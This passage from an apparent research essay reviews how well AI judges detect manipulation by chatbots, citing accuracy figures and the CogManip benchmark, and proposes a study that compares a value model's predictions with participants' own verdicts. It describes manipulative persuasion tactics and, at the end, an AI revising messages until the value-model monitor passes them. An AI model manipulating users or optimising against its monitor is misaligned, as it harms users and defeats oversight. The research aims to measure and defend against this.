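In these studies, other language models did most of the judging. Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by academic experts in manipulation and related subjects. On a harder set, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. This set came from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones.

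Williams and colleagues similarly found that their AI judges could usually recognise a chatbot that encouraged violence or agreed with extreme political views, but often missed one that discouraged a booking or left out the drawbacks of a bad idea. For the real conversations with Claude, more than 95% of the AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" counted as close even when the human's rating was "moderate".

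A larger benchmark, *CogManip* (2026), covers 15 manipulative strategies in 1,000 scenarios, each with several turns of conversation. When its developers tested 13 language models, the risks varied considerably between scenarios and strategies. They also found support for using prompts as a defence. This benchmark relies on an AI judge too, and its developers acknowledge that identifying covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation.

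An AI judge therefore helps catch blatant manipulation, but it is less reliable in the cases where a value model would be most useful. Even a judge that detected all eight cues perfectly would miss the valet, who uses none of them.

The accuracy figures also measure agreement with outside raters. An expert can label a message as an appeal to guilt, but the label doesn't show whether the recipient would have objected.

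### Comparing predictions with people's own verdicts

Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed, and Sharma and colleagues measured whether they liked the conversation. Neither group compared a model's prediction of what someone would endorse with that person's own verdict on the influence. The sleeping-tablet study could be adapted to do this:

1. A few weeks before the study, participants answer short questions about ways of influencing invented people. A value model learns from each participant's answers and from everyone else's.
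2. The researchers prepare several ways of promoting a tablet, such as a balanced comparison, a selection of true facts that favour it, an appeal to fear and a false deadline.
3. The model predicts which of these each participant would endorse. The researchers record the predictions before any conversation takes place.
4. They assign each participant to one method at random. Half of the participants read a full explanation of the method beforehand and say whether they approve of its use on them. The others have the conversation first and get the same explanation afterwards.
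5. Everyone gives their verdict again a month later.

Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so the researchers could compare verdicts given beforehand with those given afterwards without spoiling every conversation by explaining it first. The final verdict would show whether people came to regret an influence they had accepted, or to accept one they had resented. The existing studies already end by telling participants what the researchers were really doing, so asking for a verdict then would take little extra work.

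The value model would have to do better than some simple alternatives. Suppose 70% of people object to the appeal to fear. A model that predicted an objection from everyone would be right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. A personal model is worth building only if it can also identify the 30% who don't mind, so the researchers should include methods that people disagree about. They should also compare the model with a plain list of banned methods.

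To measure a miss rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study of this kind would need about 460 cases in which the participant objected. If participants objected to one influence in five, and each judged only one, that would take about 2,300 people, less than a quarter of the number in the Gemini studies.

The stakes would have to be low, since it would be wrong to manipulate participants into decisions that could seriously hurt them. People may be more forgiving of manipulation when the decision is about an invented sleeping tablet than when it is about a will. Some may also claim at the debriefing that they didn't mind, to avoid admitting they were fooled.

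A value model could also do well on methods that researchers chose and still fail when an AI searches for its mistakes. In a second round, an AI could write its own messages promoting the tablet, revise each one until the value model passed it, and send it to new participants. Researchers could vary the number of drafts the AI was allowed and use the participants' verdicts to measure how quickly the model's misses increase with each extra draft.
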